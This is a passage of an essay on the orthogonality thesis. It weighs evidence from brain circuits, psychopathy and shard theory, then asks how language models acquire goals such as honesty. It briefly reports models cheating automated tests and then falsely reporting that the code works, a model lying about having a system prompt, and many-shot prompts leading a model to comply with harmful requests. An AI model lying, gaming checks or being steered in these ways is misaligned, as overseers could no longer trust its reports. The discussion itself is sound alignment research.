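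His best human example relies on ordinary drives. People will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the gun does not make them less intelligent. People will also do many things for a salary that they would never do for their own sake. Human planning can therefore serve a huge variety of ends, as long as they are means to something the person already wants.

Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the victim into one AI. The "gunman" part would only need to check whether the AI was making progress towards some goal and punish the rest of the system if it was not. The system as a whole would then pursue that goal, but the victim's own final goal would still be to stay alive. The human evidence shows that people can pursue strange goals as means to other ends, but going from there to an AI with a strange final goal depends on the engineering.

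The rest of Armstrong's defence does not depend on human examples. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions about the world accurately. One could connect it to a less intelligent AI with any goal. This AI would ask the Oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the action that best served its goal. Armstrong argues that if an Oracle is possible, so is a superintelligent system with more or less any goal.

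Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward it receives as well as any agent could, but that no real computer could run. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Michael Timothy Bennett objects to treating an agent like AIXI as intelligent in the abstract. He shows that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on which universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) interprets its program. But Bennett is arguing against the strong claim that intelligence and goals are independent, whereas Armstrong defends the claim that unusual combinations of the two can exist.

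An intermediate position is that unusual combinations of goals and abilities are possible but take more resources to build. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by a writer called Beren that a system able to work equally well towards any goal would take too many resources to be practical. Designers would therefore give up some generality for efficiency, and a system's abilities would depend partly on its intended purpose. The human cases can't settle whether this is true, because nobody designed those people's brains for a particular purpose.

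### Does higher intelligence go with better behaviour?

If any human evidence bears on whether intelligence and goals are independent, it is evidence from large groups of people, and that evidence counts slightly against independence. IQ and psychopathy are almost uncorrelated, but in the published version of their meta-analysis, Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found somewhat larger correlations with IQ for two diagnoses that depend more on behaviour: −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder and −0.11 for conduct disorder, which doctors diagnose mainly in children and teenagers. More intelligent people behave slightly better on average, but a correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

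Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, compared the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men, tested for military service at about 18, with their criminal records. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. Adjusting for childhood social and economic circumstances hardly changed this. But when the researchers compared full brothers, the association weakened, with the regression coefficient going from −0.19 to −0.10. So about half of the association may be due to things that brothers share, such as their parents and home, although measurement error probably explains some of the weakening.

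These are correlations with behaviour, and behaviour is an imperfect guide to final goals. An intelligent man may want the same things as a violent one but get them legally through a well-paid job. He may also be better at foreseeing that violence could send him to prison, or at not getting caught. A reader commenting on *Smarter People Are Less Violent*, by Steve Stewart-Williams, adds that someone may correctly calculate that violence would benefit them. If so, more intelligence could make some people more violent.

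Writers on AI safety disagree about whether we can infer anything about machines from the correlation between intelligence and good behavior in humans. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis say that defenders who claim intelligence and goals are independent in AI should explain why the two do not seem independent in humans. One defender answered that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody should conclude from this that a rocket a hundred times larger than any yet built would be safe. A critic replied that large rockets are safer because engineers test expensive rockets more thoroughly, and that nothing similar explains why more intelligent people behave better.

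The defender has the stronger argument here. Foresight, better job prospects and family background, among other things, could explain the human correlation, but all these explanations concern people who already have roughly the same drives. The correlation is also very weak. If we treat antisocial behaviour as a scale and extend the trend beyond the human range, a machine ten standard deviations more intelligent than the average person would be only 1.3 standard deviations less antisocial, a level that about one person in ten already reaches.

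*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes a broader worry from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. This challenge to the independence claim is fair but not decisive. Education also gives people new friends, habits and prospects, so it could improve them even if intelligence by itself did not. And people who become kinder when they learn how others live may already have cared about others and only lacked the facts.

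### Is emotion part of intelligence?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) doubts that intelligence and goals can be separated. She criticises the common assumption that intelligence is "all in the brain" and could work without a body or emotions. Research on embodied cognition suggests that people build abstract concepts on bodily experience and think using the brain's sensory and motor systems. She concludes that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it is not at all clear that these are separable.

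Mitchell says that Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell overlook this. In a workshop talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she also called it a fallacy to characterise intelligence "purely", without considering the limitations, biases and goals of a particular kind of agent.

The human cases suggest that drives and cognition are partly integrated, with some drives mattering a lot for some abilities and little for others. Weakened emotions may explain E.V.R.'s disastrous decisions. S.M., who lost most of her fear, has trouble learning to avoid danger but did normally on cognitive tests. These cases support Mitchell up to a point, but she goes too far in saying that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from emotion.

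In a forum discussion of Mitchell's paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, one commenter accepts that AI systems may well have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense. But the commenter points out that sociopaths have all of these, and no one would want sociopaths to have superhuman intelligence. This is a good reply because, even if an intelligent mind must have emotions and desires of some kind, it could still have dangerous ones. Mitchell's objection would then rule out a machine with no emotions, but not one that is indifferent to people.

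According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton draws the opposite lesson from psychopathy, citing psychopaths' cognitive deficits as evidence that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. If they do, an AI with high general intelligence might normally develop a sensitivity to moral considerations too, and removing that sensitivity might seriously damage its other abilities. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral understanding. A superintelligent AI could understand ethics well enough to write excellent papers on it without caring about morality.

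That reply deals with moral understanding, but Railton's evidence might be harder to dismiss if psychopaths' lack of *concern* caused their cognitive deficits. Studies of psychopathy do not clearly show that it does. Psychopaths' best-established learning problem involves unpleasant events, and low fear may explain it better than low concern for others.

Mitchell and Railton face the same difficulty as Byrnes, since their evidence also comes mostly from humans. If we can't safely conclude from a sociopath that an AI can do without compassion, we also can't safely conclude from E.V.R. that an AI needs emotions.

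### Would the pattern hold at higher levels of ability?

The human cases involve only human levels of ability, which a superintelligent AI would exceed. Some people suspect that human morality depends partly on human limitations. People can't remember everything, work everything out alone or do without help, so they rely on rules, reputations and one another. An AI modelled on the brain might therefore be trustworthy at a human level of ability but not with ten times the computing resources. If so, even a perfect correlation between intelligence and kindness in humans would be weak evidence about superintelligent machines.

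One reply is that unusually gifted inventors do not seem to have worse motives than anyone else, and that few people would expect to become malicious if they had a better memory and more time to think. This is mildly reassuring, but gifted inventors still need colleagues, customers and the police, so we can't infer from this how someone who needed none of them would behave.

People can also change their minds about what to live for, and this ability might depend on a limitation too. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the meaning of "intelligence" changes halfway through the usual argument for AI risk. A machine that is better than humans at nearly everything should also be better at thinking about ethics, so it should be able to see that making paperclips is not worth killing everyone. It would be odd if humans could reconsider their goals but a more intelligent machine could not.

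Häggström agrees that it could, but doubts that it would change its goal. To choose between paperclips and protecting ecosystems, it would need some standard for comparing them. As long as it wants only paperclips, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its present one. There are exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and promise to make a huge number of paperclips if it does.

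Häggström thinks people are more flexible because they are confused about what their final goals are, or even whether they have any, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced by others. If he is right, some of people's openness to moral argument comes from poor self-knowledge, and a more intelligent mind might be less open to it. This is speculative, as he has no example of a mind that understands its own goals perfectly. He grants that humans reflect on their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligent AI would reflect even more, and he treats this as an open question.

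Dung offers another explanation of the difference, which is that an AI's final goal may be more like a human's need for food and oxygen than like careers or politics, which people may revise through reasoning. He adds that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI even if they are not in humans, because AI systems and humans are very different. If evidence from humans does not transfer to machines, supporters of the orthogonality thesis cannot rely on human examples, nor can critics use the human correlations or the patients whose decisions suffered as evidence against it.

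## Why can a drive fail in a brain while intelligence survives?

A drive could fail while intelligence survives if different parts of the brain produce them. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which acquires knowledge and skills during a person's life, and a Steering Subsystem, which is mostly innate and supplies drives and reward signals. A fault in the Steering Subsystem could then change what a person wants without erasing what they know. If this is why human drives can fail without cognition failing too, the human cases are weaker evidence about an AI system that has no such division.

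### The two subsystems

Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, so its first outputs are useless, like those of an untrained neural network. Experience then changes billions or trillions of these connections until the animal can recognise a face or find its way home.

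The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The genome builds specific circuits here for specific jobs. Byrnes compares them to "business logic", the programmers' term for code that carries out particular real-world rules, such as which form to attach to a California tax return. A biological rule might make an undernourished animal feel hungry, find food more rewarding, and become less fertile and less sensitive to pain. The human hypothalamus has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, or 0.3 per cent of the brain. In his review of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain*, Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a few thousand lines of simplified code could describe all of it.

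Some of these circuits work without learning. For example, a mouse's brainstem seems to contain a bird detector that connects directly to a circuit for running away. But the Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and other control signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why humans learn to seek social status and squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though the cortex learns in a similar way in both species.

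The innate circuits do not represent popularity or soy sauce, so it is not obvious how they could reward such abstract things. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone discusses this problem in *Asterisk* magazine. He would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired, yet evolution cannot have given him a circuit that recognises admired scientists.

Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. They belong to the Learning Subsystem, and each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. Marblestone illustrates this with laughter. On this theory, a baby laughs when tickled because an innate circuit responds to signs of mild danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and keeps the connections that help it predict laughter. As the child grows, the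 Thought Assessor starts responding to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as an awkward moment in a conversation.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One might predict crying, another goosebumps, and another how good or bad a thought is overall. The Steering Subsystem can apply its fixed rules to these predictions without interpreting the thought itself.

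### How hunger works

Hunger is a good test of the account because researchers have identified some of the neurons involved. When an animal goes without food, its stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin, and its levels of leptin and insulin fall. These changes activate AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. According to Scientific American's *Hungry for love*, stimulating these neurons causes voracious eating, and killing them leads to starvation.

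An animal might eat more because it feels hungry or because something has triggered the movements of eating. Siemian and colleagues therefore trained mice to distinguish hunger from fullness. AgRP neurons produced a state like hunger, but two types of neuron in another part of the hypothalamus did not.

Knowable Magazine's *Neurons that make us feel hangry* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on AgRP neurons in mice whenever the mice entered one of two areas. The mice began to avoid that area. The neuroscientist Scott Sternson concluded that the activity felt "mildly unpleasant". He suggests that this discomfort pushes a hungry mouse to leave its nest and look for food despite the risk of predators.

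An animal relies on its Learning Subsystem, not its hunger, to know where to find food. Suppose a hungry person thinks of walking to a café. On Byrnes's account, Thought Assessors predict that this will lead to food, and the Steering Subsystem responds with a strong positive signal because the body is short of energy. The signal strengthens the plan, and the person gets up and goes. After a large lunch, the same thought would produce a weaker signal, and the person would probably think of something else, even though they know just as much about the café.

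Learning also affects the hunger neurons (AgRP neurons) themselves. The sight or smell of food quiets them, but only briefly unless the animal eats. ASBMB's *The neurons that make us feel hangry* reports that Alhadeff and colleagues gave mice a sweet, calorie-free gel. At first, eating it reduced the neurons' activity. As the mice learned that the gel did not nourish them, each bite had less effect. So an innate circuit can supply a drive and still depend partly on what the animal has learned.

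Because the sight of food quiets AgRP neurons, something else has to keep the animal hungry until it eats. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* identifies this signal as neuropeptide Y, a chemical the neurons release. When researchers deleted it, stimulating the neurons with light no longer made mice eat. When they restored it in the AgRP neurons alone, stimulation made the mice eat again.

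### Where a fault changes the drive

The effect of a fault depends on where in this chain it occurs:

- If the body sends the wrong signal, the hypothalamus responds to a shortage that does not exist. This is what happens in leptin deficiency.
- If the AgRP neurons die, the animal lacks the normal push to eat even when its body needs food.
- If the Thought Assessors fail, the animal may recognise food without this knowledge affecting its appetite.
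- If the damage is to regions that store knowledge, the animal may be hungry but unable to remember where the food is.

On this account, knowledge should survive in the first two cases, because nothing has directly damaged the regions that store it. Animals starve without AgRP neurons, but that does not confirm the prediction, because an animal that has stopped eating might also have forgotten where its food was. Confirming it would require a separate memory test.

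Few of the patients described earlier had damage confined to the Steering Subsystem. S.M. lost her amygdalae, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem, and E.V.R. had damage to his cortex. Damage to the Steering Subsystem alone therefore doesn't fully explain why human drives fail.

The idea of Thought Assessors can explain S.M.'s case, though. Byrnes thinks learning in the amygdala helps connect learned concepts to innate reactions. Without her amygdalae, S.M. could still know that a snake was dangerous, but this knowledge would no longer trigger fear. Carbon dioxide could still make her panic if it acted directly on innate circuits, without a learned prediction. Losing the connection between concepts and reactions would also explain why she was calm before the test. The explanation fits the facts well, but it was proposed after they were known, and other theories of the amygdala might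 fit them too.

### Evidence from the variety of neurons

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that the two subsystems also differ in their cells. Several teams have mapped the whole mouse brain by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells. They found thousands of types of neuron, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types over and over. Before these maps, neuroscientists had long expected great variety in the cortex because it is so important for thought, and one estimate put it at as many as 1,000 cell types.

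Chen and Macosko compare how the number of types grows with the number of neurons in a region. The relationship has roughly the form

number of types ∝ (number of neurons)^*a*.

If *a* were 1, a region with twice as many neurons would have twice as many cell types. In the learning regions *a* is below 1, so larger regions mostly contain more copies of the same cells. In the steering regions *a* is above 1, so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko suggest that an animal can increase its capacity to learn by adding copies of the same circuit, whereas each new reflex or drive needs its own circuit.

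We would expect this if Byrnes were right, but the varied cells may not be there to produce drives. The brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing. To swallow, dozens of muscles must contract in the right order and coordinate with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. A region might need many types of neuron just to control bodily functions like these.

Stimulating these regions provides more direct evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which activating certain groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea or the experience of social isolation. They also describe patients who felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous, when doctors electrically stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. So deep regions can affect complex social motives as well as hunger and thirst.

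Chen and Macosko's review has not been peer reviewed, and it does not independently support Byrnes's theory, since they thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. The data on cell types do not depend on him. Marblestone also cites the cell-type finding, from a 2023 study by Chen's team, as evidence for Byrnes's theory, so he and the review rely largely on the same evidence.

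Marblestone adds evidence from other animals. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This is consistent with a brain that trains many predictors separately. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the remembered one, but the error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned, as it would if an innate circuit used a Thought Assessor. Marblestone still describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly may require very large brain-mapping projects.

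Byrnes also notes that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. He takes this to mean that flexible intelligence requires a very large Learning Subsystem. The comparison supports the idea that intelligence depends mainly on the learning regions, but it doesn't show that drives come from somewhere else.

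### Why might evolution separate them?

Byrnes thinks the brain needs separate innate circuits because the cortex learns from scratch. For a mouse, a dark shape growing larger overhead often means that a bird is attacking. The mouse's visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise this pattern, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to the circuit for running away. The genome can instead build a second, simpler visual system with a predictable layout and connect that system to the escape circuit. In mammals, this second system is the superior colliculus in the brainstem.

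Byrnes argues that the brain's two visual systems do different jobs, although some writers regard having both as clumsy design. The innate one can react to danger from birth, which a mouse needs because it can't learn to escape from birds by trial and error if the first error kills it. The learned one can recognise things that evolution could never have anticipated, such as the smell of one particular tree.

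Pressure to limit wiring may also favour separate parts. Connections between neurons take up space and use energy, so evolution should favour brains that do the same work with fewer or shorter ones. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated the evolution of small networks that received a pattern of eight pixels and had to decide whether the left and right halves each contained an object. When selection depended only on correct answers, the networks rarely divided into modules, which are groups of units with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. When selection also penalised connections, the networks became significantly more modular, often with separate parts for the left and right halves. They also adapted more quickly to new tasks.

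The simulation shows that penalising connections can produce modules, but those modules followed a division already present in the task. The simulation had no drives, so it cannot show that evolution would separate drives from knowledge. Byrnes's argument about innate reactions is more relevant to that question. If pressure to limit wiring helped make brains modular, language models differ in this respect, because their training does not normally penalise the number of connections. They may become modular for other reasons, but we can't assume that they will divide where brains do.

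### Is this just the triune brain again?

Byrnes's account resembles the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. According to that theory, evolution added a "limbic system" for emotion on top of a "reptilian brain", followed by the neocortex, the home of human intelligence. Neuroscientists now reject it. The earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three supposed layers.

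Byrnes agrees that the triune theory is wrong, but says his own theory does not require one subsystem to be older than the other. He thinks the first vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that even fruit flies have something similar. Chen and Macosko likewise divide the brain by how its parts compute. They also think the deep regions produce more than base urges, and attribute compassion and curiosity to innate drives too.

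This reply deals with the evolutionary objection, so the contrast with AI doesn't depend on a discredited account of how the brain evolved. But the boundary between the subsystems is still uncertain. Chen and Macosko include the pallidum, where K.D. had his strokes, in the Steering Subsystem, whereas Byrnes describes that subsystem as basically the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist who wrote *A Thousand Brains*, makes a similar division but keeps the terms "old brain" and "new brain". He says the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals or values by itself. On Byrnes's reading, Hawkins infers that engineers who copy only the neocortex will not create a dangerous AI, since a model without goals is like a map lying on a table.

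Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build an AI without goals, because it wouldn't be useful. Its safety would therefore depend on the whole system, including whatever gives it goals. This is a strong reply to Hawkins's conclusion about risk, but it accepts his premise that the neocortex has no goals of its own. That premise may not transfer to a language model, because a model trained to predict human writing also learns how people pursue their goals.

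### Are emotion and cognition really separate?

Some neuroscientists would object to any sharp division between motivation and thought. *On the relationship between emotion and cognition* (Pessoa, 2008) argues that complex behaviour depends on shifting groups of brain areas, none of which should be labelled specifically emotional or cognitive. The amygdala, for example, affects attention and perception as well as fear.

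Byrnes can accept much of this. He divides the brain into learned and innate circuits, and he thinks ordinary emotions involve both. Shame at a professional mistake requires the cortex to understand the situation, a Thought Assessor to connect it to an innate reaction, and the Steering Subsystem to produce that reaction. On his account, the two subsystems have different jobs but constantly work together.

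Whether intelligence can survive the loss of a drive probably depends on the drive. Researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat by stimulating one small group of cells. Nobody has found an equally simple way to turn on human compassion, which may depend on many circuits and on a detailed understanding of other people. Pessoa's view is therefore more of a challenge to the claim that intelligence can survive the loss of the social drives that matter most in arguments about AI.

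If human social drives are widely distributed in the brain, then brains and AI differ less in this respect, because a trained network may also spread its motives across many of its parts. But this would not make the human cases better evidence about AI, since clean dissociations would then be less likely in humans too, at least for concern for others.

### Are human values learned too?

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner also challenges the contrast, by arguing that people must learn most of their values because the genome cannot specify them directly. He compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody can say beforehand which parts of the network will represent it, so the programmer can't write code in advance that finds the concept and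 counts the trees the AI believes exist.

Turner says the genome similarly cannot build a circuit that finds thoughts about death in the cortex and makes them frightening. It also cannot detect when someone is thinking about their family or cheating on a partner. But it can build circuits that respond to the senses, because nerves from the eyes and ears arrive in predictable places. For example, an innate circuit might recognise cute faces and trigger a reward.

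Turner argues that an innate circuit could not rely on every brain learning the concept of a person in roughly the same place. The brains of people who are blind from birth develop very differently, so such a circuit would target the wrong place in their brains and could not explain why they care about others. Turner's subjective estimate of the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought was 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo and later lowered it to 3.

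Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, so those thoughts are more likely to influence the person's decisions in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such an influence a shard and think human values consist of many of them.

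The podcast AXRP (2023) introduces shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what human development and AI training have in common. One criticism is that it treats learning as too piecemeal. The forum post *Shard theory* compares it with research in psychology and neuroscience and finds that it does not address top-down influences on what people value. For example, someone who decides on principle to stop eating meat may change their behaviour in many situations at once, without a separate reward in each.

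Others think Turner underestimates the genome. A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* points out that animals had circuits for regulating their bodies before they evolved a cortex. The cortex receives signals from these older circuits, so it can learn to associate an armed stranger with bodily fear even though the genome never specified where in the brain that idea would be. Turner replied that he expects some of this to happen, but knows of no evidence that it gives the genome real access to abstract concepts.

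Another commenter suggests that a simple innate circuit can guide learning at a critical stage of development before the learned circuit takes over. Imprinting seems to work like this. A newly hatched duckling follows a moving object roughly like its mother, and learns to recognise her in detail. If the first suitable object is a person, it may follow the person instead. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes proposes several mechanisms of this general kind, including simple innate visual cues and involuntary attention, but he calls his proposal a sketch.

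These replies attribute more influence to innate circuits than Turner does, but they still give learning a large role. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, guesses that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Beren Millidge goes further in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He argues that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, and that low-level rewards help connect these concepts to behaviour. He admits that this is speculative and that many details are probably wrong.

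If Turner or Millidge is right, brains and AI differ less than Byrnes's two subsystems suggest. An adult's belief in justice would depend on learned connections in the cortex, much as a language model's values, if it has any, depend on its trained weights. Cases like leptin deficiency would show how hunger can change on its own, but would be weak evidence about whether someone could lose their belief in justice and keep everything else.

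A difference would remain, because the innate circuits keep working throughout a person's life. Byrnes holds that all human motivation ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem, including ambitions such as understanding the universe. If so, an adult who lost the innate rewards behind friendship should gradually stop caring about their friends. Under shard theory, the friendships are more likely to survive, because years of learning have already shaped how the person makes decisions. An adult whose friendships survived would be more like a trained AI model that keeps pursuing a goal after its developers remove the reward function. None of the patients described earlier lost only their innate social rewards, so their cases can't show which prediction is correct.

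## Where do a language model's goals come from?

Before training, a language model has nothing like the brain's Steering Subsystem. Its weights are random, so it has no drives or knowledge. Once it is trained, many of its goals come from the user. If someone asks for a soup recipe, the model writes one and doesn't keep pursuing that goal afterwards. But some dispositions, such as a tendency not to deceive people, appear whatever the user asks for, and these must come mostly from training.

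### How a model might learn not to deceive people

Companies often give a language model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. Suppose the instructions tell the model to keep them secret, and a user asks what they are. The model could answer that it can't disclose its system prompt, or that it doesn't have one. Both answers keep the secret, but the second is a lie. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this example in *the persona selection model* (2026), a post about the character of AI assistants.

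Pretraining penalizes a model only for poor predictions, so it doesn't reward honesty. The training text contains witnesses under oath, swindlers, people who admit they don't know and people who bluff. The model has to predict what all of them say, so it learns a good deal about what lying is and who tends to do it. In one story that a pretrained model completed for the Anthropic post, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. It is hard to write that ending without keeping track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

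A pretrained model can produce both honest and dishonest answers, and the preceding text largely determines which it gives. Saying that it prefers either would be an overstatement.

Post-training often begins with examples of good answers. The penalty is the same as before, but developers now choose the text. If they include "I can't disclose that", the model becomes more likely to say it. It may learn a stock reply to this one question or a general habit of honesty, since both fit the example.

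When people or other AI models compare answers, the training signal is a preference for one whole answer over another. A rater who doesn't know about the system prompt may well prefer the lie because it sounds more helpful than a refusal. Even careful raters can only penalise the lies they notice. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's predictions, so this stage mostly makes some existing ways of answering more common.

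Automatically checked rewards can favour dishonesty, because a model that gets faulty code through the tests and then reports that the code works receives full marks. Steven Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that some early training tasks of this kind had bugs, and that models succeeded by lying and cheating. He also mentions anecdotal reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat much more than earlier ones.

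Developers can also train a model's character directly. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) explains that character training uses the same algorithms as other post-training but targets traits, values and manner. It adds that little research on the subject had been published by mid-2026. Outsiders therefore can't say how much of a particular model's honesty comes from character training.

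A model might even learn to mislead people without acquiring anything like a motive to deceive. The Anthropic post describes a hypothetical pretrained model that can imitate two people, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or it might imitate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the user is still misled.

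### No part built in advance to supply drives

The genome builds circuits for hunger before an animal has eaten anything, whereas developers of a language model build no such circuits. The closest equivalent is the reward function, which they design in advance but which stays outside the network.

So some human faults have no direct counterpart in a model. Leptin deficiency, for example, acts on an innate hunger circuit, which an untrained network doesn't have.

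Training can still produce specialised parts. Researchers study them by looking for features, patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to a particular concept or behaviour. Minder and colleagues (2025), whom *the persona selection model* cites, found that under 1 per cent of the features they examined were specific to the post-trained model. These features often relate to behaviours like refusing a request or responding to false information. A trained model might therefore have a small part that works somewhat like a drive for honesty, even though nobody put it there.

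The lack of innate parts distinguishes language models from humans, but only in where they start. It removes one reason to expect that a model's motives could fail separately from its knowledge, but it doesn't rule that out.

### Knowledge and values in the same weights

A model learns that Paris is the capital of France and that people disapprove of lying. It learns both from the same text and stores them in the same weights. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to language models.

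His argument starts with the people who write the text, who usually recommend things their readers will find both correct and acceptable. A model that learns to continue their writing will tend to do the same. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with "OK". If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will plan an efficient factory. It will not suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible next step.

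Heylighen also thinks that intelligence *needs* values to tell it what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he counts about 60 turns in a game, which gives

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could check them all against a goal. Language models avoid the problem by considering only plausible next words, and Heylighen argues that human values help to determine what is plausible. He expects that an AI with a single goal and no other values would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

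Heylighen is probably right about what models learn by default. If every developer trains on human writing, capable models will tend to pick up human values along with human knowledge, which counts against the independence claim. But this does not refute the possibility claim, because things learned together may still be separable later. For example, a child may learn French and Catholicism from her grandmother in the same conversations, then lose her faith at 20 and still speak French.

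Changing weights that serve both knowledge and values could damage both, or it could alter the values and leave nearly all the knowledge intact. Only experiments can show which happens.

Pretrained models already give some reason to expect that goals and cognition can be separated. A model is likely to complete "Killing innocent people is" differently in a fanatic's manifesto than in most other texts, but it can use the same grammar and knowledge of the world in both cases. Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that the training texts would include plans for murder or theft, but such plans appear in texts such as crime novels.

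He puts the probability that a model would propose turning people into paperclips at zero, except perhaps for a model trained on commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. The exception matters because models have been trained on writing about it. In *the persona selection model*, Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude such a goal, and think it was drawing on familiar stories about AI. Still, human writing had made the paperclip goal a plausible continuation.

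The argument about relevance shows that an intelligent system needs some way to narrow down its options, but that way need not be ethical. AlphaZero narrows its search through chess moves without having learned any human values. Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is a closed world and real life is far messier, but a good swindler copes with real life by ignoring nearly everything around him except what matters for the swindle.

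### No reward after release

The brain's innate circuits send reward signals throughout life. When developers release a language model, they normally freeze its weights and stop using the reward function. Heylighen points out that such a model doesn't learn from the prompts it receives. If a user's insults seem to upset it, the only trace is in the record of that conversation, and deleting the record removes it.

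This makes one common explanation of the human cases hard to apply to language models. Levodopa could restore some of K.D.'s motivation, presumably because his brain was still using the signals that the drug strengthens. A released model no longer receives rewards. If its honesty depended on continuing rewards, every model would become less honest on release. Any honesty it has must come from its weights and its input.

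The difference isn't absolute. Developers keep training new versions, and a conversation can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. For example, a model that would normally refuse a harmful request may comply if the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with such requests. A model might also learn during training to judge how good a plan is, and keep doing so after the reward function is gone. It would then have an internal source of motivation that could, in principle, be damaged separately. But that source would be learned, more like one of Byrnes's Thought Assessors than like the hypothalamus.

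### Learning by predicting people

Byrnes thinks language models imitate people in a way that is profoundly unlike anything in the brain. If a training text reads "She told him the" and the next word is "truth", training makes the model more likely to predict "truth". Since a language model writes by choosing from its own predictions, it also becomes more likely to *write* "truth" in a similar context. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

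The process is less direct in people. Someone who hears a sentence can learn to expect its sounds, but to say it they have to send commands to the mouth and larynx, and there is no simple way to convert the expected sounds into those commands.

Byrnes says that people imitate one another because they want to, consciously or not, and that this wanting ultimately comes from reward. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does. Pretraining has no such filter, so the model learns to continue the sentences of admired and despised people alike.

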